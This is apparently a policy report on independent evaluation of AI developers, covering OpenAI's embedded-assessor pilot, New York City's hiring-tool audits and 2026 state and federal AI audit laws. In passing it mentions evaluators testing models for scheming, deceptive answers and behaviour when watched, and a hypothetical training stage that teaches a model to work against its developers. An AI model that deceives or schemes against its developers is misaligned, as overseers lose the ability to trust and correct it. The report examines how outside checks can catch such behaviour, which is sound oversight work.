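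The assessors work on site, which makes it harder for secrets to leak. Transluce will use devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides, along with some of its own tools. It will therefore have considerable control over how it tests the models, but much less over the devices and infrastructure it uses. The study of African evaluation projects treated both kinds of control as part of independence.

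If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the dispute with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, or approach the committee directly. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete findings, so it can judge whether a redaction hides something important.

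Transluce describes the committee as independent. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign website, points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 board members also sit on the company's board. How much this overlap matters depends on which of the Foundation's board members sit on the committee. But whoever they are, every stage of the process Transluce describes takes place inside OpenAI or the Foundation that controls it, and no outside arbiter can overrule either.

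### What employees can tell the assessors

Apollo can talk to some OpenAI employees, but it can publish what they say only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement, which the protocol calls an attestation, or if Apollo has its own evidence. If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a system for monitoring models was switched off for three weeks. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. If it had no access to the records, it could ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report that it had asked for a statement relevant to monitoring and had not received one.

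How much readers should learn from a refusal depends on how often OpenAI refuses when the matter is harmless. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the matter is damaging to the company, and that OpenAI refuses to attest to 60% of damaging matters but only 10% of harmless ones. After a refusal, the chance that the matter is damaging rises to 0.12 ÷ 0.20, or 60%. If OpenAI also refuses to attest to 60% of harmless matters, the chance stays at 20%. OpenAI could therefore make its refusals uninformative by refusing as often on harmless matters as on damaging ones. Apollo could reveal this tactic by publishing how many statements it requested and how many it received.

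The attestation rule has a reasonable purpose. Engineers can be wrong or out of date, especially about other people's work, and the rule gives OpenAI a chance to correct mistakes. Engineers would also soon stop talking to an assessor that published everything they said. But the rule makes OpenAI's co-operation most important where the assessor has no documents to rely on.

It is also harder for employees to approach Apollo than for Apollo to approach them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves a list of employees for these conversations in advance. If anyone else contacts the assessors, OpenAI has to be involved before they have a substantive discussion. An employee who isn't on the list but has a serious worry would therefore have to let the company know they wanted to talk. OpenAI told NPR that assessors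 can ask to speak to people not on the list, which helps if the assessor already knows whom to ask for.

### Conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods

The protocol also covers conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period usually bars people from moving between an evaluator and the company it evaluates until a set time has passed. This would partly address the conflict that arises when evaluators hope for a job at the company, which METR's disclosures at Anthropic could not cover. An evaluator who must wait two years to take a job at OpenAI has less reason to impress its managers than one who must wait two months.

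Rules about individual jobs may not be enough, because a client may want to buy the whole assessment company. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but its owners know that one of their assessment clients might pay billions for the company, a much larger incentive than a job offer. A useful conflict statement would include whether any talks were continuing and whether Goodfire had agreed not to reopen them for a while.

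A METR investigator has a family tie to the OpenAI Foundation's board, which critics raised over the Hugging Face investigation. The concern is harder to dismiss for the OpenAI assessments because they began after the relative was appointed to the board. Keeping that investigator off the assessments would be a fairly simple solution.

### What OpenAI can remove from a report

Apollo's terms let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions and how well readers can assess them. Its two reports will also list the questions it could not answer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes OpenAI's agreement to them as an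 essential part of the pilot.

The ban on removing unfavourable findings is good but probably weaker than it sounds. Almost anything an embedded assessor learns is non-public, so OpenAI could call an embarrassing passage commercially sensitive and remove it. Apollo's right to explain what is missing protects it better, because a suspicious redaction would make OpenAI look bad even if nobody could prove the motive.

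Transluce has editorial control over its report and a similar right to say when restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. But under its contract, it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. If it found that OpenAI's tests caught 90% of deceptive answers from a released model and 50% from an internal one, the board committee would see both figures, but the public would see only the 90%.

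This exception is a problem because some of the most serious risks may arise before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A main reason to put evaluators inside a company is to let them examine models that outsiders can't use. OpenAI understandably wants to keep unreleased products secret, but it could let Transluce publish its findings once a model is released, or publish them without identifying the model.

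Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the principles OpenAI issued in September also included time to fix problems before findings are published. Security researchers commonly allow this time, because publishing a flaw before anyone has fixed it helps attackers. The argument is weaker for a finding that a training method encourages deception. Attackers may gain little from knowing this, and the fix could take months, so a set deadline for publication would be much better than waiting for OpenAI to finish.

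These terms still improve on earlier ones in at least one respect. According to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison, OpenAI's evaluators needed the company's approval to publish work done before a model's release. Apollo and Transluce can now publish a critical conclusion, as long as they can support it without the material OpenAI removes.

### How the terms compare with what evaluators asked for

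The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, wrote a letter in September 2026 setting conditions for this kind of work. They concern independence, plurality of views, transparency and editorial control. The pilot does reasonably well on some of them:

| Condition | What the pilot provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Transluce takes no payment, and the protocol covers conflicts of interest | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and controls any extra access |
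| Plurality of views | Four organisations with different expertise | OpenAI chose all four, and each has its own assignment |
| Transparency | Apollo and Transluce can describe the limits on their work | Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Editorial control | Transluce controls its text, and Apollo can keep unfavourable findings in | OpenAI can seek redactions of the evidence behind them |

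Having four assessors makes the pilot look better than it is. Four organisations will certainly notice more than one would, but their assignments differ, so the others may not correct a mistake by Transluce about OpenAI's internal tests. A real second opinion would require two assessors to examine the same question separately. Apollo and METR come closest, since both are looking for misbehaviour that arises in training.

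OpenAI's power to approve Transluce's staff is the most worrying limit on independence. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are sensible grounds. But suppose Transluce proposed eight people and OpenAI rejected the two who had criticised it most, citing confidentiality. The remaining six could write an honest report that was milder than the full team's. Transluce has promised to disclose refused requests for access, but its announcement contains no similar promise about rejected staff. Publishing the number of people OpenAI rejected, with the general reason for each, would fill this gap without naming anyone.

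Transluce discloses more about itself than most evaluators in the Audit Cards study did. It publishes a list of its team and a policy on independence, and its final report will describe its working conditions using the Forum's AEF-1 standard. Outsiders can also try Docent, its tool for analysing how AI agents behave, which is probably better evidence of technical skill than a list of degrees.

Information about training and selection is still largely missing. Transluce's announcement does not explain how it will choose its embedded staff or prepare them for the work. Reviewing another organisation's tests takes somewhat different skills from writing your own, so it would help to know whether the team had practised on a set of tests with known faults. It is also unclear how OpenAI chose these four organisations, which an audit card would cover.

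Apollo Research's history with OpenAI may be its most relevant background. The two have worked together to test methods meant to stop models from scheming and to study how models respond when they know they are being watched. Apollo presents the pilot as building on this work. The experience should make its team much quicker at finding problems, but it could also make Apollo slower to doubt methods it has spent months studying. Apollo's website also promotes a monitoring product called Watcher, so a full account of its interests would include whether OpenAI is a customer.

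### Altman's promise and the dismissed researchers

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed the field and Anthropic had made a similar pledge. The pilot does not provide this access. The clearest evidence is Transluce's statement that its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce has strong reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI, so its view is more persuasive than a rival's or a campaigner's would be.

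Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to the company's internal Slack messages. Messages matter because they show what staff thought before they knew an assessor would ask. For example, a formal safety document might describe a monitoring system as reliable while the engineers who run it complain to each other that it keeps failing.

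OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Both points are fair, and a first attempt with limited access is better than none. OpenAI also says the pilot fulfills its commitment under the White House accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. But he notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger promise, and he suspects the company is retreating from it.

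By early October, OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety and might have defended that promise, reportedly for sharing information with METR. They have denied misconduct, and said afterwards that they feared OpenAI was retreating from embedded evaluation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. When OpenAI announced the pilot, he called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise".

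A company can have good reasons to discipline people for passing on confidential material, and outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI had such reasons here. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the dismissals show why self-policing is dangerous. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out and is therefore hardly neutral. But even if OpenAI was entirely justified, the dismissals could do harm, because other employees will see that dealing with evaluators can be risky. They may then tell the assessors less, particularly if they have to go through the company first. A written promise not to punish honest answers to an assessor's questions would help, and OpenAI would give up very little by making it if it doesn't intend to punish them.

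### The argument over Apollo's scope

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) contrasts this with the original announcement, in which OpenAI offered selected public and unreleased models, relevant training data, monitoring systems and researchers who could provide context.

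OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company had intended to give. He also said OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions during the talks. The two sides may have understood the agreement differently. Words like "selected" and "relevant" give OpenAI wide discretion, and Chen's reference to "initial" access suggests that more could follow. Such ambiguity is a good reason to settle the list of models and records before an assessment starts, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended.

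Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access offered was less than OpenAI had announced and not enough to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to examine. Von Arx founded Nightingale, so the memo is not independent of the opinion she gave NPR. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo itself had earlier said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

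A narrow assessment that finds nothing can leave most of the risk in place. Suppose there is a 30% chance that one of ten stages in a model's development taught it to work against its developers, with each stage equally likely to be responsible. If an assessor checks all ten stages perfectly and finds nothing, the chance falls to zero, but if the assessor checks only one, it falls to 0.27 ÷ 0.97, or about 28%. A report on the one-stage check would be accurate, but someone who read only the headline might find it almost as reassuring as a report on all ten.

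OpenAI's own advice would help to prevent this. In its playbook for third-party evaluations, released on 28 May 2026 (Ellis, 2026, *OpenAI Outlines Playbook for Third-Party AI Model Evaluations*), OpenAI recommends that a report specify which claim the evaluation was designed to test. If Apollo can examine only one part of one model's training, its report should make a claim about only that part.

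The public knows about this dispute because an assessor was willing to argue openly. Without Meinke's statement, people would probably have kept believing that Apollo had everything OpenAI listed in November. But after Chen's response, another evaluator in Apollo's position might save its complaints for the final report, months too late to make a difference.

The outcome also matters for regulation. OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models and that outside organisations can evaluate them. Faisal points out that this argument holds only if the outside checks are independent and thorough.

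### What would make the findings useful

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has argued that access alone does not make an evaluator's findings useful. Even if OpenAI gave all four organisations everything they asked for, someone would still have to act on their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on decisions about developing AI.

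On this measure Goodfire, the least independent of the four, might have the most effect, because its findings go directly to the people who can change how OpenAI trains its models. Transluce's findings will go to a committee and to the public, but its announcement doesn't describe what OpenAI has to do in response. If Transluce found that one of OpenAI's tests missed half of all deceptive answers, OpenAI could keep using the test.

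*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. A six-week visit can show how good OpenAI's tests were in December and January, but the company may have new models and different tests by spring. A company can also prepare more easily for a short visit. OpenAI could reasonably answer that it makes sense to try six weeks before agreeing to something permanent.

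Publishing a response to each finding would be an easy improvement. OpenAI could state whether it accepted the finding, what it planned to change and by when, and the assessor could later check whether it had made the changes. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment with deeper access in early 2027. They have not finalised the details, so they still have time to include such responses.

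## New York City's hiring audits: a legal duty without a test of the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators access voluntarily, but New York City law requires employers that use certain kinds of hiring software to get an independent audit every year. The law sets almost no requirements for the auditors. Several studies have since examined the audits employers bought.

### What the law requires

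Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants, or staff seeking promotion, in the city. The tool might score CVs, rank candidates or recommend whom to interview. The law and its rules, set out in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), allow an employer to use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing this requirement in July 2023.

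The rules cover fewer tools than the law's title suggests. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each. The employer needs an audit, but wouldn't if it gave the score 30% and one of the interviews 40%.

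The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each group, and the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. Local Law 144 does not require an employer to stop using a tool that does badly in the audit, though other laws against discrimination still apply. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

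### Who may do the audit

The rules define an independent auditor as a person or group "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment". They exclude anyone who helped use, develop or distribute the tool. They also exclude anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor (the company that made or sells the tool) or has a significant financial interest in either. These restrictions are sensible, but they don't stop an auditor from taking a job with the client as soon as the audit ends.

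There is no equivalent rule on competence. An auditor needs no qualification, training or experience, and the city keeps no list of approved auditors. While the city was writing the rules, at least one person argued that auditors should be regulated too, in a public comment on *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the web page of the department that enforces the law (DCWP).

An employer doesn't have to publish the auditor's name, though nearly all do. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) could not identify the auditor in 3.4% of the audits they studied. But the required summary does not have to include the auditor's experience, how the employer chose it, or what else it sells to the employer.

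The rules cover methods in slightly more detail, specifying a minimum calculation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that, beyond this minimum, the auditor decides how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### One calculation and the data behind it

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward. The auditor then divides that rate by the rate of the most selected group to get the impact ratio. American regulators generally follow a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

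Suppose a retailer uses a screening tool that several other employers also use:

| Data | Men who move forward | Women who move forward | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer | 60 of 200 (30%) | 36 of 200 (18%) | 0.60 |
| Other employers | 900 of 1,800 (50%) | 864 of 1,800 (48%) | 0.96 |
| All of them together | 960 of 2,000 (48%) | 900 of 2,000 (45%) | 0.94 |

The retailer's own ratio is 18 ÷ 30 = 0.60, which looks bad. But the rules let it rely on an audit of the pooled data, as long as it gave the auditor its own records. It can therefore publish 0.94 without breaking any rule or making an arithmetic error.

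The calculation takes so little judgement that Galdon Clavell and González Sendino's audit firm built software to automate the required tests, which they describe in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025). Choosing and checking the data takes much more skill. For example, an employer may limit the data to a particular period or region, and under the city's guidance the audit need only explain why.

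Missing data can matter just as much. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, giving an impact ratio of 0.84. The example leaves out 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the ratio would fall below 0.8.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates and 16 of them are men, women are interviewed at a quarter of the men's rate, and the audit doesn't have to report this.

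### Who became an auditor

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people, most of whom sold audits or related services, between July 2023 and January 2024. The interviewees worked for data science firms, law firms, consultancies and compliance software companies, among others. Their backgrounds included software engineering, labour economics, occupational psychology and ethics. The management consultancies that audit AI under other laws were not doing this work at the time.

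The interviewees had no shared idea of what an auditor does. Some prepared clients for an audit, some carried it out, some also advised clients on fixing problems, and some certified that another firm had done an audit properly. Two who prepared clients refused to call themselves auditors because they thought an auditor shouldn't give advice. They also said their work paid better than auditing. Others saw no conflict in both auditing and advising the same company.

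Many interviewees audited companies they already had a relationship with, so buyers seem to have relied on familiarity here too. One argued that working closely with clients improved the clients' record-keeping and therefore the audit. This is plausible, but an auditor with an established client also has more to lose by upsetting it. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit, on the grounds that it was independent. This appears to have been a clear breach of the rules, which exclude anyone who works for the employer.

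Getting data was often the hardest part. The employer is legally responsible for the audit, but the vendor often holds the records and may not want to share them. Some clients had never recorded applicants' race or sex. Auditors are not allowed to guess these, for instance from people's names, but interviewees said this still happened. One client with no data on gender assumed that half its applicants were women.

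One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The interviews can't show how often this happened. Groves and colleagues found some interviewees through their own contacts and through other interviewees, and some auditors with published work declined to take part.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. Three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced more than half of the reports.

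Auditors did even the simple calculation differently. The rules require dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. But 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison. In some tables, the selection rate didn't match the applicant numbers beside it.

About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, which the rules allow when there are too few records. The city set no standards for test data so that better methods could develop. Some audits used randomly generated scores for invented applicants, which can show very little about how a tool treats real ones.

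Outsiders could probably spot this only because the rules require the summary to describe how the auditor obtained its test data. Disclosing methods exposed worthless tests, though it didn't prevent them. Disclosure about real data was much less useful, because readers often couldn't tell how much of a pooled dataset came from the employer that posted the audit.

Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits. If all of those applicants in an audit belonged to whichever group was being examined, a deliberately extreme assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. If they had the same mix of groups as the applicants whose race and sex were known, the figure was still 28%.

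One auditor reported that tools had "passed" its standards, even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool on anything. The auditor may have been lenient, or its clients may not have published the audits that their tools failed.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practising auditors, sets out criteria for Local Law 144 audits that go beyond the required calculations, on the grounds that mathematical tests alone miss much of the harm. An employer can buy this more thorough kind of audit, but the law gives it no extra credit for doing so.

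### Why a missing audit may be legal

Most employers seem to have published nothing. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each as if they were looking for a job. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mainly from employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, so it is probably weak evidence about restaurants or warehouses.

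It would be a mistake to conclude that the other 95% broke the law. An employer with no published audit might:

- use no hiring tool
- use one without knowing about the law
- have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool
- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit and be keeping it private
- have notified applicants by email or post instead of on its website
- have posted the documents where the students didn't find them.

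Some of these are breaches, but an outsider can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They contacted the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it had stopped using such tools for New York City jobs, though it's unclear whether this made its hiring fairer.

An employer with a bad result also has a reason to hide it, because publishing it could help someone sue for discrimination. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for non-compliance at $547,500 a year. If the chance of paying that is 1%, the expected fine for hiding the audit is only $5,475 a year.

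Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports they found were below 0.8, although people in the audit industry said many tools, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. But some employers do post bad results. In the larger collection from 2025, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, though a single audit can contain dozens.

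### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one.

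The department relied on complaints, and Wright and colleagues note that the law gave it no power to investigate proactively. Applicants who don't know that software screened them are unlikely to complain. The department received two complaints in two years, according to STMicro's *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, and only three of 12 test calls to the city about the law reached the right place. A summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) says the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, so null compliance is a problem for the regulator as well as for researchers.

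The department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. In November 2026, WilmerHale told businesses in *Don’t Try This in New York City* to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which has more money, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. It is unclear how much of this enforcement will focus on hiring software.

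### Which weakness caused which problem

Critics often describe the law as a single failure, but better rules for auditors would have fixed only part of it.

| Problem | Most likely cause | Would stricter rules for auditors help? |
|---|---|---|
| Few employers posted an audit | Narrow scope and weak enforcement | Hardly at all |
| Clients kept bad results private | Weak enforcement and fear of lawsuits | Hardly at all |
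| Employers audited themselves | Weak enforcement of an existing rule | Hardly at all |
| Auditors used random scores or calculated ratios differently | No standards for auditors or test data | Yes |
| Pooled data hid an employer's own result | The rules allow pooling | Only if they also covered the choice of data |

Stricter enforcement alone could make some audits worse, because more employers would have to buy an audit and publish the result, giving them more reason to look for an auditor who chooses flattering data. Like a developer that mainly wants a clean report, an employer that wants only to comply has no reason to pay $50,000 for a rigorous audit if a $5,000 one also satisfies the law, especially when the rigorous one is more likely to find something embarrassing.

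The evidence that employers buy audits this way is indirect, since none of these studies collected prices. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the first hurdle was clients asking whether the audit was a good use of resources, which at least suggests that many were not looking for the most thorough one.

The most useful extra disclosure here would probably be about data rather than auditors' training. If the retailer had to publish its own ratio of 0.60 beside the pooled 0.94, readers would learn much more than from the auditor's CV. Disclosing the auditor's other work for the client would also help, because the rules leave so many choices to the auditor's judgement.

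Few job seekers are likely to read these audits. The students often failed to find an audit after clicking through an average of 19 pages, and Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours assembling their collection. Researchers, lawyers and regulators could make better use of the audits if employers had to file them in a public register, as Gerchick's team recommends. A register would also preserve old audits, which some employers and auditors now overwrite by posting new ones at the same web address.

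## Laws of 2025 and 2026 that say who may audit AI

New York City's law bars auditors with certain ties to the employer or vendor but, unlike several newer rules, doesn't require auditors to be competent. In 2026 Illinois, California and Connecticut passed laws on independent checks of AI, and members of Congress put forward two federal proposals. A European code from 2025 also sets conditions for outside evaluators. These rules differ most in who decides whether an evaluator is good enough, and several still leave that decision to the company being evaluated.

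### Three state laws compared

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at the firm Skadden, calls this a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York, which already required such developers to disclose safety information.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's main safety rules, which include publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks and following it.

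California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an auditor apply to the state's Government Operations Agency to be designated an independent verification organisation (IVO). The second, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register. From 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI rules must first join the register.

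| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | The audit report lists who took part | The application shows the organisation's qualifications | The entry lists any certifications or accreditations |
| Training | No specific requirement | No specific requirement | No specific requirement |
| Methods | The report explains the method and the information reviewed | The application gives proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods | The entry includes a standard procedure and the basis for any claims about its accuracy |
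| Conflicts of interest | The report lists staff conflicts and how the auditor manages them | The agency must consider how the applicant manages them | The auditor must avoid them but need not list them |
| Who checks the auditor first | Only the developer | The agency | Nobody |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | The agency's criteria | The register entry, possibly with trade secrets removed |
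| How an auditor loses approval | There is no approval to lose | The agency suspends or ends its designation | The agency removes it from the register |

None of the three laws specifically requires auditors to disclose their training. SB 813 comes closest, because the agency could ask about training when it decides what counts as evidence of competence.

### Illinois: a compulsory audit by an auditor nobody approves

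The Illinois Act requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience "employing or contracting with" experts in the safety of advanced models. On a literal reading, a consulting firm that employed such experts last year might meet the experience requirement even if none of them worked on the audit. The firm would still need to be competent to do the audit, but the Act doesn't specify how it should demonstrate this, or to whom.

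In practice, the developer first decides whether an auditor is competent. The state's attorney general could later argue that an incompetent firm's work was not the audit the Act requires, and seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the developer would pay the penalty, and the auditor could keep working for other clients.

The attorney general may also find it hard to tell that an audit was poor. The developer must publish the audit report and a summary within 30 days of receiving the report, but can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer can redact their copy on the same grounds. The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns allow. The Act gives the auditor no right to say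 publicly whether it agrees with them, a right METR has under its October terms with Anthropic.

The rules on money are clearer but also leave gaps. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the Act doesn't define "financial interest", so a court might have to decide whether Accenture could audit Anthropic, given that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in their partnership. The same question arises on a much smaller scale for non-profits that accept free use of developers' models. The Act also has no cooling-off period, so an auditor's employee could join the developer straight after the audit.

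Even so, the published Illinois report should be more informative than most evaluation reports are now. None of the seven reports by outside evaluators in the Audit Cards study disclosed anything about conflicts of interest, how the evaluator was selected, or its contract. An Illinois report must cover conflicts and name, or at least list, the people involved, so readers have something to look up. It does not have to explain why the developer chose the auditor, what it paid, or which other auditors it approached.

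The biggest change is that the auditor must receive "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read them on site, and can restrict copying and note-taking. "Materials" clearly covers documents, but it is less clear whether it covers unlimited queries to an unreleased model. An auditor that wants to test the model may therefore have to argue that it can't judge compliance without doing so.

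### California: a register and a voluntary designation

The register under AB 1405 mostly contains what auditors write about themselves. An auditor gives the state its name, the laws it audits under, its certifications, a description of up to 500 words, and the procedure it follows. The agency publishes this with a warning that registration is not an endorsement. The law does not require the agency to check that the description is true before registering the auditor.

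The register would still help a buyer. Shea Brown's complaint that impressive online profiles don't reveal whether someone has ever done an audit would partly apply, because auditors don't have to list past audits. But they must explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy or validity of their methods. A buyer could compare an auditor that writes "We follow ISO standards" with one that writes "We tested our method on 50 systems with known faults," and ask the first why its answer is weaker.

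The law also requires the people on an audit to "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities necessary", which fits the evidence that good audits need teams. They can't audit their own work, and they can't take part if they had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as an employee of the client in the past 12 months. An earlier version would also have banned auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law only bans them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

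Anyone can report misconduct, and audit firms aren't allowed to punish employees who do. The agency can investigate and remove an auditor after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem. An auditor that loses its registration can't sell these audits in California. But the audit report goes to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it, so outsiders will struggle to notice bad work. Most useful complaints will probably have to come from inside the audit firm or the client.

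The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence and competence if they follow their own profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. This avoids duplicate regulation, but the board has far more experience judging financial audits than judging whether someone can test an AI model.

SB 813 gives the state a much larger role. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs. It must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has staff with "sufficient technical expertise", manages its conflicts of interest, and operates and is managed independently of the company it assesses. "Sufficient" is as vague as "demonstrated", but SB 813 requires a public body to define it and publish the definition.

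An IVO can lose its designation, and the agency's procedures for this must consider poor standards, false statements, conflicts, inadequate records, security lapses and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence. Each IVO must also report every year to the agency and the legislature, with redactions where needed, on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence. The law doesn't require the agency to publish the original applications, although they would probably be the most useful documents for a buyer.

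SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, and it gives IVOs no right of access. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". Developers may have some legal reason to use it, since an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A hospital or insurer could also require an IVO's report before buying a product. MLex (2026) described the California laws as only the first step towards future audit requirements.

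A California designation would be good evidence of "demonstrated competence" in Illinois. But California's criteria for IVOs are due by the day Illinois starts requiring audits, and the register can follow a year later, so some developers may have to choose their first Illinois auditor before any IVO exists.

### Connecticut's pilot and the federal proposals

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes a smaller experiment in Connecticut. HB 5222, passed in May 2026, lets the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five expert-led independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against state risk standards. Companies take part voluntarily, and those that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

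The limit of five lets the department examine each applicant closely, and results from five organisations using the same standards would be easier to compare. But the first five could gain clients and experience while everyone else waits, even if they were not the best available. If the state publishes the reasons for its choices, rejected applicants will at least know what to improve.

Both federal proposals would combine official licensing with regular assessments:

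- The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an IVO licensed through the Department of Commerce.
- The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, released as a discussion draft in June 2026, outlines audits twice a year by IVOs licensed mainly by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body. It would also override some state AI laws.

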